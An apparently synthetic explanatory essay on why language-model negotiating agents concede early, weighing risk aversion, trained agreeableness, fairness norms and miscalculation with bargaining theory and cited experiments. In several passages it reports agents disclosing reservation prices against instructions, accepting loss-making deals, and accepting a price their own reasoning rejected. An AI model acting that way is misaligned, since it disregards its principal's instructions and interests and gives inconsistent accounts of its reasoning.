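# Risk aversion and trained agreeableness as explanations of early concession by language models in bargaining

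## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now negotiate prices and contract terms for people and firms. In many experiments they concede early, meaning that they accept or offer terms more generous than the other side needed in order to agree. One explanation is that the model weighs the chance of ending with no deal as a risk-averse bargainer would. Another is that its training to be helpful and polite makes it favour settlement regardless of the money at stake. Early concession could also come from a preference for equal splits or from bad arithmetic, so it is rarely possible to tell from a single case which explanation is correct.

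### A bicycle for $65

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude trade on behalf of 69 employees in an office marketplace. The employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, and had no say after that. Claude agents (copies of the model acting on their own towards a goal) posted the listings, haggled and closed the deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reproduces one of the sales. A buyer's agent advertised for a bike and said in the advertisement that it had up to $100 to spend. A seller's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair for around $75. The buyer's agent offered $55, the seller's agent suggested splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer's agent agreed at once.

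The buyer's agent could probably have paid less than $65. Anthropic ran the marketplace four times in parallel with the same people and goods, and in another run the same seller sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the seller's agent in the $38 sale was Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model than Claude Opus 4.5, which got $65, and Anthropic does not give the lowest price the seller would have taken. Still, the buyer's agent could have made at least one more counter-offer and did not.

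Perhaps the model treated more haggling as a gamble, because the seller might have lost patience or found another buyer, while the $65 price was certain. This is the risk-aversion explanation, or fear of no deal.

On a second reading, the agent conceded out of accommodation, and the gamble played no part. Accommodation means conceding because one values agreement, or the other side's approval, in itself, apart from one's own payoff. An accommodating agent would have taken the $65 even if the seller had promised to wait all week.

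The price is also exactly halfway between $75 and $55, which could reflect a fairness norm. A fairness norm is a preference for a particular division, such as an equal split, whoever the other party is, and a model trained on human writing has seen many examples of people splitting the difference. But human fairness may not explain the whole pattern. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had people and two models from 2024 play the same trading game. The people proposed trades that fitted fairness norms and were refused more often, while the models made more generous proposals, which other models usually accepted.

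Finally, the agent may have wanted the lowest price but bargained badly. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, 2026) told models what the other side valued. The models used this information early and accurately in their reasoning, but did not reliably turn it into better offers, and the opening offers largely determined the final deal. A buyer's agent can also mistake its budget for its target price. When Zhu, Sun and colleagues (*The Automated but Risky Game*, 2025) gave buyer agents a generous budget and told them to get the lowest possible price, the agents tended to accept as soon as the price fell below the budget.

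Some of the agent's eagerness in the bike sale came from the buyer's instructions, which complicates the example. The buyer had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy, down on his luck, who would be much happier if he made the purchase.

### Payoffs, surplus and breakdown

Invented values for the bike help to distinguish these readings. Suppose it is worth $100 to the buyer and $30 to the seller. (The real buyer's $100 was a budget for the whole market, so the bike may have been worth less.) *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard arithmetic: a buyer who values the item at *v* and pays *p* gains *v* − *p*, and a seller whose cost is *c* gains *p* − *c*. The two gains always add up to the surplus, *v* − *c*, which is $70 here, and the price only determines how it is divided. With these invented values, each side gains $35 at a price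 of $65, so that price would satisfy a fairness norm about gains as well as one about offers.

A party's disagreement payoff is what it receives if the negotiation ends without a deal. So far that has been zero for both. If a second seller offers an equally good bike for $80, the buyer's disagreement payoff rises to $20, since it can walk away and still gain that much. Textbooks call this fallback the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, measure each party's surplus as its payoff from the deal minus the payoff from its fallback, which brings the total for the bike down from $70 to $50. The prices that both sides prefer to walking away now run from $30 to $80. (Early concession is no law of nature for these systems, incidentally: in the same work GPT-5 matched or beat trained business students.)

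The acceptance threshold is the worst offer a party will accept, which for a buyer is the highest price it will pay. A buyer who cares only about its own payoff should accept a take-it-or-leave-it price that gives it more than its disagreement payoff. That means any price under $100 if there is no second seller, or under $80 if there is one. If bargaining can continue, the buyer should hold out for a better price, because refusing may bring one. How much better depends on the breakdown risk, which is the probability that refusing an offer ends the negotiation without a deal.

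The same calculation can represent accommodation as a refusal cost, which is the payoff a party will give up to avoid saying no. A buyer with a refusal cost of $10 and no second seller would pay up to $110 for the bike worth $100 to them. Risk aversion could not produce that purchase, because refusing a final offer gives a certain payoff of zero. Anyone who considers only payoffs would prefer that to a certain loss, however cautious they are.

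Loss-making acceptances do occur. In one negotiation run by Erdogan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 played a buyer to whom the item was worth 41.4. The prompt stated that agreement, equality and fairness earned no extra reward. On the last message, when the model could only accept or refuse, it accepted a price of 55. Its private note in the same reply worked out a loss of 13.6 and concluded that it should reject. Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing price in 13 of its 270 negotiations against itself, and in 11 of the 13 its note recommended refusal. (The experiment's software blocked these trades.)

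That rules out risk aversion for these cases but not accommodation. A more mundane explanation is at least as good, which is that the reply format put the decision first and the rationale last, so the model may well have committed to "accept" before it did the subtraction.

Two more terms concern who is who. The principal is the person or firm on whose behalf the model negotiates, and the counterpart is the party on the other side. Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a user who hopes to pay $500 for a product but would go to $1,000 if necessary. The user's agent needs the higher figure in order to know when to walk away. A seller's agent that learns it knows how far to push. (The bike buyer's agent, it will be remembered, put its ceiling in the advertisement.)

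A negotiating model therefore works for one party while it reads and answers messages from another, and its developers may want it to be pleasant to both. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, states that Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party "without representing their interests in the negotiation". Accommodation occurs when that consideration leads the model to concede on price.

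### Risk aversion

In the bike example, suppose that there is no second seller and that the buyer refuses $65 and repeats its offer of $55. The buyer then has an 80% chance of gaining $45 because the seller gives in, and a 20% chance of gaining nothing because the seller leaves. Refusing therefore gains the buyer $36 on average, $1 more than the sure $35 from accepting. A bargainer that considers only the average, which economists call risk neutral, would refuse. A bargainer that takes the sure $35 is risk averse, meaning that it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average payoff.

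The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that a bargainer finds as good as the lottery. For the risk-neutral buyer it is $36. For a risk-averse buyer it is lower, and the size of the gap measures the aversion. A common textbook assumption is that a risk-averse buyer values each amount by its square root, so each further dollar adds a little less value. The lottery is then worth 0.8 × √45 ≈ 5.367 to the buyer, and the sure amount with the same value is 5.367², or about $28.80, so this buyer would readily take a certain $35 over the lottery.

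A risk-neutral bargainer may also accept quickly. With a breakdown risk of 25%, the lottery's average drops to $33.75, and the risk-neutral buyer takes the $65 price too. An experimenter can call an acceptance risk averse only if they know what odds the bargainer faced, or believed it faced, and nobody knows those odds in a free-form chat about a bicycle.

Calling a model "risk averse" describes a pattern in its choices, without assuming that it feels fear or anything else. Risk aversion also does not have to be a fixed trait. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents all ran on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct but had different risk preferences because of the personas in their prompts. When paired on a joint task, the agents moved towards each other's preferences. A measurement of a model's risk aversion therefore applies to a particular prompt and partner,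 and may not hold if either changes.

### Post-training, and two simple games

The suspected source of accommodation is how developers train chat models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers typically start by having the model imitate good example answers. People then compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict these judgements, and developers adjust the chat model so that its answers get higher scores from the second model. This process of comparison and adjustment is called learning from human preferences, or reinforcement learning from human feedback.

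If the people comparing a model's answers prefer agreeable ones, training on their choices rewards agreeableness along with quality. Researchers attribute sycophancy partly to this training. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what the person addressing it says or wants, at the expense of accuracy or its task. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) argue that a model trained to be agreeable has a built-in incentive to concede too soon, apart from any failure of reasoning. They offer this as a candidate explanation, and their experiments did not vary the training. The argument also has a gap, because the training rewards pleasing the user, who is normally the principal, whereas conceding in a negotiation pleases the counterpart. Experiments are needed to show whether the habit carries over.

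Two games from experimental economics help distinguish fairness from caution. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. Because the second player cannot refuse, the risk of breakdown cannot explain a generous division. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse, in which case both get nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, yet people often reject low ones.

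### Why the cause matters

Early concession is sometimes what the user wants. One employee in Anthropic's marketplace asked for an agent that would come across as nice and not as a haggler, because the other traders were coworkers. A firm buying supplies usually wants something else, and small sums add up over many contracts. Liang and Xu (2026) note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. If such agents concede too early, the firm needs to know what to fix.

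In the earlier example, accepting $65 is worth $35 to the buyer. The table shows what refusing and repeating $55 is worth to three kinds of buyer in three cases: the original, one with a second seller offering an equally good bike at $70, and one with a seller who promises to keep the $65 offer open. The accommodating buyer is risk neutral and has a refusal cost of $10.

| Buyer | As before | Second seller at $70 | $65 offer stays open |
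|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | $36.00 | $42.00 | $43.00 |
| Risk averse (square root) | $28.80 | $41.76 | $42.90 |
| Accommodating | $26.00 | $32.00 | $33.00 |

The risk-averse buyer stops conceding when its disagreement payoff rises or the breakdown risk disappears. Its principal can therefore prevent early concession without changing the model, by lining up another supplier and telling the agent about it. The accommodating buyer accepts $65 in all three columns. This contrast depends on the refusal cost. At $5 instead of $10, the accommodating buyer would also switch in the second and third columns, so one change of behaviour does not show which explanation is correct.

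An accommodating agent needs different instructions, a different interface or different training. Telling it to be tough may not be enough, since Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of aggressive instructions on what buyers paid. More specific settings had more effect in Liang and Xu's experiments, where the numerical patience level that the prompt assigned to each agent affected the division of the surplus more than any other factor. Restricting the agents to numerical offers, with no free text, also changed the division, though in different directions for different developers' models. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that further post-training made a small model more likely to refuse unfavourable proposals and to concede mainly on points of little value to it.

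Miscalculation has a simpler remedy, an automatic check that the deal makes money before anyone signs it. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one party 19.2% of the time, against 0.6% or less for the stronger groups. A profit check would catch all of those contracts, but it would pass the $65 bike deal because the buyer still comes out $35 ahead.

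## How readily language models concede

In most concessions in experiments, as in the bike deal, the model gains something but less than it could have. How common concessions are depends on which of four measures is used: the agreement rate (the fraction of negotiations that end in a deal), speed (the number of rounds it takes to reach one), the share of surplus (the part of the joint gain that one side keeps), and how often a deal leaves a party worse off than its disagreement payoff would have. Descriptions of language models as agreeable tend not to distinguish these measures, although a model can be high on one and low on another.

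In the bike example, which uses invented values, the buyer's agent kept $35 of the $70 surplus at a price of $65, and $62 at a price of $38. Both sales count as agreements without a loss, so telling them apart requires measuring the buyer's share of the surplus.

### Trading coloured chips

The fullest comparison with people comes from Qian and colleagues, who recruited 216 people in the United States for an online trading game and then had language models play from the same starting positions. Three players each begin with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has a private value for every other colour, between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip, so two players who value blue differently can both gain from a trade. The players take turns proposing swaps, three each, and the other two accept or decline. In one game, a player offered six red chips, worth $0.60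 each to them, for eight green ones and gained $4.00 − $3.60 = $0.40. The people earned a cash bonus equal to the value they had added to their chips.

The models were the May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers also programmed Bayesian agents for comparison. Each agent tracks what the other players' values might be and rules out any possibilities that an acceptance or refusal contradicts. It then proposes the trade that earns it the most on average, allowing for the chance that nobody accepts, so it is risk neutral by construction. The table gives the results for the game with three colours.

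| Players | Group's share of the possible gains | Proposer's average gain from an accepted trade | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

People and GPT-4o captured about the same share of the possible gains. People mostly swapped chips one for one, while GPT-4o offered nearly two chips for each one it asked for, and most of the gain went to whoever accepted. Every player in the group was a copy of the same model and took its turn as proposer, so GPT-4o could get back on one turn what it gave away on another, and the total gains don't show how generous its offers were. It would presumably have done worse against a tougher counterpart, but Qian and colleagues never mixed people and models in one group.

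Models that made generous trades early in the game often lacked the chips for a better trade later.

A refused proposal uses up one of a player's three turns but does not end the game. The Bayesian agents asked for much more, were often refused and still earned the most, although their counterparts were easy, since a Bayesian agent accepts any trade that gains it even a cent. The models seem to have given up more to get their proposals accepted than a risk-neutral player would, which is equally consistent with risk aversion and accommodation. The paper suggests both as causes, along with a learned dislike of unequal outcomes, and does not try to separate them.

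Some of the models' generosity was probably bad arithmetic. People were shown the value of a proposal on screen before they sent it, while the models had to calculate it themselves. In the two-colour game, Gemini lost an average of $0.31 on each of its proposals that was accepted. Its prompt had told it never to propose a trade at a loss and had explained that it could pass by asking for more chips than anyone had, so a player that was merely cautious would have passed instead.

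GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are old models, and not all the models that played this game showed the pattern. About 90% of the proposals from two smaller 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, were to trade one chip for one chip, which gained the proposer almost nothing but seldom left it worse off. That looks more like a fairness norm or a fixed habit than generosity.

### Agreement and speed

Liang and Xu tested newer models on a harder problem. A seller who can make a product for 30 a unit negotiates with a buyer who can resell it for 60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). The two sides exchange offers and messages for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree. The nine models were a strong, a middling and a weak one from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Liang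 and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations, including a core set of 2,160 in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

In that set, 98.9% of negotiations ended in a deal. There was something to gain in every case, so ideal bargainers would have agreed every time. The agreement rate is weak evidence of how readily models concede unless the set includes negotiations that ought to fail.

Zhu and colleagues tested 232 models while choosing which to include in *PieArena*. Each model negotiated the sale of a site against a copy of itself six times, and every possible deal broke a condition that one side could not give up. Of the 232 models, 149 walked away every time, so more than a third agreed at least once to something that one side's instructions ruled out. Such a deal could result from a tendency to agree or from losing track of the instructions, and a pass-or-fail test cannot distinguish between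 the two.

The speed of a settlement is also hard to interpret, because a quick deal can come from conceding too easily or from correctly foreseeing the outcome. Liang and Xu compared their models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each side does the best it can against the other and learns what it can from the offers. Delay reduces what the players gain in their game, by an amount that they varied, so players who can foresee where the haggling will lead settle after 1.25 rounds on average. The models took 2.98 rounds, which is slow by that standard. The strongest models were the slowest, at 3.25 rounds, and always reached a deal. The weakest took 2.75 rounds and failed most often.

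Counting rounds also misses how the offers move. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, fitted a curve to each side's offers in the sale of a house for which the buyer would pay at most $235,000 and the seller would take at least $225,000. The curve is

y = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

where x is the turn and y the offer. The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1, so the offers start near one level, move, and settle near another. Here d is the middle of that movement, b is half its size, a is its pace, and c determines when it happens. A rigidity index summarises the curve:

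rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| · T)

T is the number of turns, and 1.32/|a| is the number of turns between the curve's two sharpest bends. With six turns and a = 1, the index is 0.78, and the bargainer concedes in one short burst and otherwise keeps its offer unchanged. With six turns and a = 0.25, the index is 0.12, and the concessions are spread over most of the negotiation.

Human pairs from an earlier experiment scored 0.64 as buyers and 0.72 as sellers, and their median price was $230,000, exactly halfway between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum. Two of the four small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, settled with their own copies at $225,000, the seller's minimum. They took 5.0 and 5.3 turns, close to the human figure of 5.6. Some sellers had told the buyer their minimum early on, against instructions.

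The index is low both for a bargainer that yields a little on every turn and for one that hardly moves at all, because both produce a nearly flat curve with a small *a*. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, which Shah and colleagues interpret as over-compliance, but this buyer opened at around $225,000 and typically closed there, at the best price it could get.

### Who keeps the surplus

The share of surplus is the measure closest to what a principal cares about, and it is where the measures diverge most clearly. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had five models from 2025 haggle over items from Craigslist and Amazon, each against every other and against itself, in both roles, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The models could chat freely but made binding offers through a separate command, so it was always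 clear what a model had offered or accepted. The table shows two of their buyers alongside two cases from Liang and Xu. Both experiments allowed ten rounds, but the games differ, so the rounds are comparable only within each experiment.

| Model and role | Experiment | Deals reached | Rounds | Share of surplus | Own loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, buyer | Bergemann and colleagues | 98.0% | 6.5 | 47.2% | under 1% |
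| Gemini 2.5 Flash, buyer | Bergemann and colleagues | 86.4% | 5.7 | 24.3% | under 1% |
| Qwen3-Max, seller | Liang and Xu | 100% | 3.8 | 8.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, buyer | Liang and Xu | 96.8% (average for its tier) | 3.4 | 39.8% (profitable deals only) | 33.9% |

Qwen3-Max took more rounds than any other model in its experiment, always reached a deal and never made a loss, but as a seller it conceded more than nine tenths of the surplus to a copy of itself. GPT-4o-mini kept a respectable share of the surplus in profitable deals, but it also agreed to many unprofitable ones.

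Neither risk aversion nor trained agreeableness easily explains the behavior of Gemini 2.5 Flash. As a buyer, it conceded early, giving up 67% of its remaining margin in a typical round, the most of the five models, and it finished with the smallest share. But it also ended without a deal more often than any other buyer. A bargainer that is averse to ending with no deal, or that values agreement for its own sake, should be more likely to reach one. As a seller, the same model closed 94.9% of the time and kept 57.6% of the surplus, so its poor results as a buyer were not due to a fixed trait of the model.

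A model can also concede quickly and still keep most of the surplus. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, so it had more room to come down. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin in a typical round, faster than any other seller, but kept 77.0% of the surplus.

Shares also differ by developer. When models bargained with their own copies in Liang and Xu's experiment, buyers kept 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen also did poorly as a seller when the three developers' strongest models bargained with each other. Qwen3-Max kept 27.3% in that role, against 47.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. This may be partly because Gemini 3 Pro typically claimed 82–92% of the surplus in its first offer, whereas Qwen3-Max as a seller tended to answer with its cost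 plus a margin.

Liang and Xu argue that the differences between developers count against a general explanation from post-training, because a shared tendency to favour buyers would push every developer's models the same way. This is right about a tendency to favour buyers, but accommodation could well vary between developers, since they train their models differently. Self-play is also a poor test for accommodation, because two equally accommodating copies would each give way to the other, and the effects could cancel out, leaving an even split that looks like no concession.

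Strong models do not appear to concede readily when they bargain with people. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues had business students sell a property to GPT-5, with only the price to settle. The students had just taken a negotiation course, but GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. The students received extra coaching for a job negotiation with several terms, in which they took 53.8% and GPT-5 took 46.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

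The thirteen models in the same work also played each other, and some did much better in one kind of negotiation than in another. Claude Opus 4.5, the model that paid $65 for the bike, got the highest share of all when there were several terms to trade off (58.9%). When there was only a price to haggle over, it got 44.7%, the third lowest. Calling a model a soft bargainer therefore means little without naming the task. (The newest models in these comparisons date from late 2025.)

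Anthropic's office marketplace involved real goods and owners who cared about the outcome. In the run that counted, Claude agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The bike sale fit a wider pattern. Across all four runs, Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more than Haiku 4.5 for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was only $12. An Opus seller got $24.18 on average from a Haiku buyer, against $18.63 from an Opus buyer. As with the bike, these figures do not show how the surplus was split, because Anthropic does not report each side's walk-away price.

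The employees did not notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Principals may therefore be slow to discover that their agent concedes too much. The price gaps are also evidence against the claim by Shah and colleagues, based on four small models, that better models do not negotiate better.

### Deals worse than no deal

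Most loss-making deals seem to be mistakes by weaker models rather than extreme cases of accommodation. In Liang and Xu's core set, the strongest tier made no loss-making contracts. The weakest tier's rate was 19.2%, and nearly all of these contracts came from two models, GPT-4o-mini, which made them in 36.2% of its negotiations, and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). The tier's third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made them in only 2.9%, and it is the only one of the three that is a reasoning model, meaning that it can write out its working before it answers.

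Miscalculation would produce this pattern, because a model that calculates badly will sometimes mistake a loss for a gain, and these mistakes should disappear as its calculations improve. Accommodation, unlike risk aversion, could also produce such deals, but it does not readily explain why they disappear in stronger models. Those models have also been through post-training, and there is no obvious reason why a tendency to agree should fade just as a model learns to calculate expected revenue.

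It also matters which side made the mistakes. A seller can check a contract by multiplying the quantity by its unit cost, but a buyer has the much harder task of estimating how many units it will sell when demand is uncertain. Of the 138 loss-making contracts, 109 had the buyer paying more than the goods would bring in on average, and 29 had the seller charging less than cost. An accommodating model has no particular reason to concede more often when it is buying. Qwen2.5-14B is a partial exception to this pattern, as half of its loss-making contracts were on the seller's side. Buyers with low demand erred more often than buyers with high demand, but this is less useful for separating miscalculation from agreeableness, because when the margin is thin, either a small mistake or a slight reluctance to refuse can make a deal unprofitable.

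The inference is limited because the prompts told every agent to refuse a loss, and stronger models are better at following instructions as well as calculating. A strong model might be somewhat inclined to agree and still obey the rule. Liang and Xu similarly note that a loss-making contract may result from a miscalculation, a skipped check, or disobedience. The two worst models were also among the oldest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of better reasoning from that of other improvements since then.

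Newer models can also concede readily, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when it tried to accept losing prices. The reply format in that case put the decision first, so Sonnet 5 may have been in much the same position as a model that cannot write out its working before it answers.

Bergemann and colleagues included 200 items on which no price could benefit both sides, so the right outcome was no deal. GPT-4.1, as a seller, agreed to sell below its minimum in 11.5% of these cases when the buyer was o3. Its average over all five opponents was 2.3%, which matches a rate of 11.5% against o3 and zero against the other four. The average for Gemini 2.5 Flash likewise matches 9.5% against o3 and zero against the others. Simple miscalculation does not fit this pattern, because checking a price against the minimum only required comparing two numbers, which was no harder against o3 than against any other opponent.

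Something o3 did must have caused the difference. Bergemann and colleagues attribute it to pressure from a stronger bargainer, and if a seller can do the arithmetic but yields to pressure anyway, accommodation is at least a possible explanation. But o3 may simply have made more offers below the seller's minimum, which would give a careless seller more chances to make a mistake. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how often each seller refused such an offer.

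Arithmetic errors may explain most of the loss-making deals, but they do not explain the low shares. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues checked whether each model could correctly state its payoff from the deal it had just made. In negotiations with several terms, o4-mini at its high reasoning setting was correct 95.8% of the time and almost never agreed to anything worse than its fallback, yet it got 36.5% of the surplus, the lowest share of the thirteen models. Grok 3 was correct only 15.3% of the time and got half the surplus. Over 3,270 deals in which both sides gained, the side that calculated correctly did no better than the side that did not, after adjustment for which models were playing.

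When Liang and Xu raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.2, the negotiations got shorter and the buyer's share stayed about the same. This is limited evidence about whether extra reasoning helps a model bargain, since GPT-5.2 played both buyer and seller and any improvement would have helped both equally.

A bargainer can also understand every payoff correctly and still plan badly. Cosentino and colleagues had two reasoning models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, negotiate the purchase of a car with ten terms, including price and colour. In some negotiations, they gave one side a ranked list of what the other cared about. A seller who knows that the buyer badly wants an extended warranty should charge for it. But with Qwen3-235B, when only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one. The sellers moved towards what the buyer wanted and did not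 reliably get anything in return. When the researchers required the model to name one thing to give and one thing to request before making each offer, individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. The outcome alone is not enough to tell whether such a seller lacks a plan or would rather please the buyer.

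## How fear of ending without a deal lowers a bargainer's demands

Fear of ending without a deal might explain the low shares of the surplus that arithmetic errors don't explain. Economists worked out decades ago how much this fear should reduce a human bargainer's share, and when it should have no effect.

### Nash's division of $100

Suppose two parties can divide $100 however they like, but both get nothing if they do not agree. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for predicting the division. The rule uses utility, a number that represents how much a party values an amount, as the square root did in the bike example. For each possible division, the rule multiplies the two parties' gains in utility compared with having no deal. Nash's prediction is the division with the largest product.

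Nash chose multiplication because he wanted a rule with four properties, which *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) sets out. The parties waste nothing, and they do equally well if their positions are identical. The outcome stays the same if they lose options they would not have chosen, or if either party's utility is measured on a different scale. Nash proved that only the product rule has all four properties. Scale makes no difference because multiplying one party's utility by ten, for example, makes every product ten times larger, so the same division still has the largest product.

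Now let one party, the cautious one, get a utility of x^a from x dollars. If *a* is 1, every dollar is worth as much as the last and the party is risk neutral. If *a* is 0.5, its utility is the square root. The other party is risk neutral and gets the remaining 100 − x. Since both parties' utility without a deal is zero, the product is

x^a · (100 − x)

Moving a dollar to the cautious party makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. In proportional terms, the first grows by about a/x and the second shrinks by about 1/(100 − x). The product keeps growing as long as the gain is greater than the loss, so it is largest where the two are equal:

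a/x = 1/(100 − x)

Multiplying out gives a(100 − x) = x, and therefore

x = 100 · a/(1 + a)

With *a* = 1 the parties get $50 each. With *a* = 0.5 the cautious party gets only $33.33. (As a check, the equal split gives a product of √50 × 50 ≈ 354, while the split that gives the cautious party a third gives √33.33 × 66.67 ≈ 385.)

*On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) describes a more intuitive version of Nash's rule, which explains why the cautious party accepts a smaller share by comparing how much risk of breakdown each side would run to get its way. Suppose an equal split of $100 is on the table and the risk-neutral party holds out for $66.67. It will run a risk of up to 25%, because a 75% chance of $66.67 is worth $50 on average. The cautious party, choosing between giving in for $33.33 and insisting on $50, will run a risk of only up to 18%, because with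 square-root utility it values an 82% chance of $50 no more than a sure $33.33. The risk-neutral party will accept more risk, so the equal split fails. If both were risk neutral, the party defending the equal split would run a risk of up to 33%, and the demand for $66.67 would fail.

### The lowest offer worth accepting

Nash's model does not describe any offers or refusals. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, supplied them. In one of their models, the parties take turns to make offers, and each refusal may end the negotiation. A party considering an offer of x must therefore compare it with a gamble. If it refuses, it gets a later offer, y, with probability 1 − p, and its disagreement payoff, d, with probability p, which is the breakdown risk. It should accept if

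u(x) ≥ (1 − p) · u(y) + p · u(d)

where u is its utility.

Suppose a party that rejects the current offer has an 80% chance of getting $60 later and a 20% chance that talks break down and it gets nothing. A risk-neutral party should accept any offer of at least 0.8 × $60 = $48. For a party with square-root utility, rejecting has an expected utility of 0.8 × √60 ≈ 6.20, so it should accept any offer of at least 6.20², or about $38.40. An offer of $45 would distinguish the two, because only the risk-averse party would accept it.

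In real bargaining, nobody guarantees the $60. What a party can expect later depends on both sides' attitudes to risk, and a counterpart who knows it faces a cautious bargainer will offer less. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives equations that determine both sides' offers together, with each party offering the other just enough that it would gain nothing by refusing. The table shows the solutions for dividing $100 with a risk-neutral counterpart. In each cell, the first figure is what the bargainer gets if it makes the first offer, and the second is what it gets if the counterpart does.

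| Breakdown risk per refusal | Risk-neutral bargainer | Square-root bargainer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $55.56 / $44.44 | $40.98 / $26.23 |
| 5% | $51.28 / $48.72 | $35.06 / $31.64 |
| 1% | $50.25 / $49.75 | $33.67 / $33.00 |

As the breakdown risk shrinks, who goes first matters less, and the shares approach Nash's $50 and $33.33. This complicates testing for risk aversion by making breakdown unlikely. If the later offer is fixed at $60, cutting the risk from 20% to 1% raises the cautious party's threshold from $38.40 to $58.81, and it behaves almost like a risk-neutral party. If the two sides bargain freely, the same cut still leaves the cautious party with about a third of the money. Such a test is much easier to interpret when the experimenter also controls what the bargainer gets after refusing.

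The source of the disagreement payoff matters as well. Take two risk-neutral parties who face a small breakdown risk, and suppose that one of them receives $20 whenever the talks collapse. Nash's product becomes (x − 20)(100 − x), and that party's share rises from $50 to $60. Suppose instead that it can walk out and collect $20 elsewhere whenever it likes, but gets nothing if the talks collapse by accident. Then the $20 changes nothing, as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein explain, because nobody would believe a threat to leave for $20 when staying is worth $50. Only an exit worth more than $50 would improve the deal. A model that ignores a poor alternative offer may therefore be bargaining correctly. (The second seller in the bike example is different, because the buyer can still go there after the first seller has left.)

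In these models, the parties know each other's attitude to risk. Two language models meeting in a marketplace do not have this information. Osborne notes that a more risk-averse person should behave more cautiously whatever they expect the other side to do, but that this also changes what the other side does, so the final effect depends on what each knows. The risk of breakdown may also depend on how tough the parties are, as it does in a model by the economist Rasmusen. In that model, the party with the larger share has less reason to be tough because it would lose more if talks broke down.

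### Where risk aversion makes no difference

On a final offer, refusal ends the negotiation for certain, so p is 1 and the acceptance rule becomes u(x) ≥ u(d). Anyone who prefers more money to less will accept if x is greater than d and refuse if it is smaller, whatever the shape of their utility curve. The shape also has no effect if p is 0 and the later offer is certain. Risk aversion matters only when the result of refusing is uncertain, so it cannot explain paying $110 for the $100 bike when refusing is certain to cost nothing.

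Every test that tries to distinguish risk aversion from accommodation depends on this condition, which is stricter than it looks. Telling a model that breakdown is impossible does not remove the gamble if the model does not know what the next offer will be. Calling an offer final does not remove it either if the model suspects a bluff. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein point out that a bargainer can dismiss a threat to walk away unless the other side would want to carry it out.

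A known cost of delay is not a risk. If refusing an offer is certain to shrink a later $60 to $48, the lowest offer worth accepting is $48 for both risk-averse and risk-neutral bargainers. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, delay reduced what the players could gain, so a model might have settled early for that reason alone.

### When the deal itself is the gamble

The deal has been the safe choice in the cases so far, but sometimes refusing is safer. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that risk aversion can help a bargainer if a possible agreement is a lottery that might leave it worse off than no deal. The other side then has to offer better terms to persuade it to take the risk.

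For example, a builder with $40 is negotiating the fee for a repair. The job has an even chance of going wrong and costing the builder $40. Without the job, the builder keeps the $40 for certain. A risk-neutral builder would work for any fee above $20, the average cost. A cautious builder with square-root utility would want a higher fee, at least $22.50, because at that fee the average of √62.50 and √22.50 equals √40.

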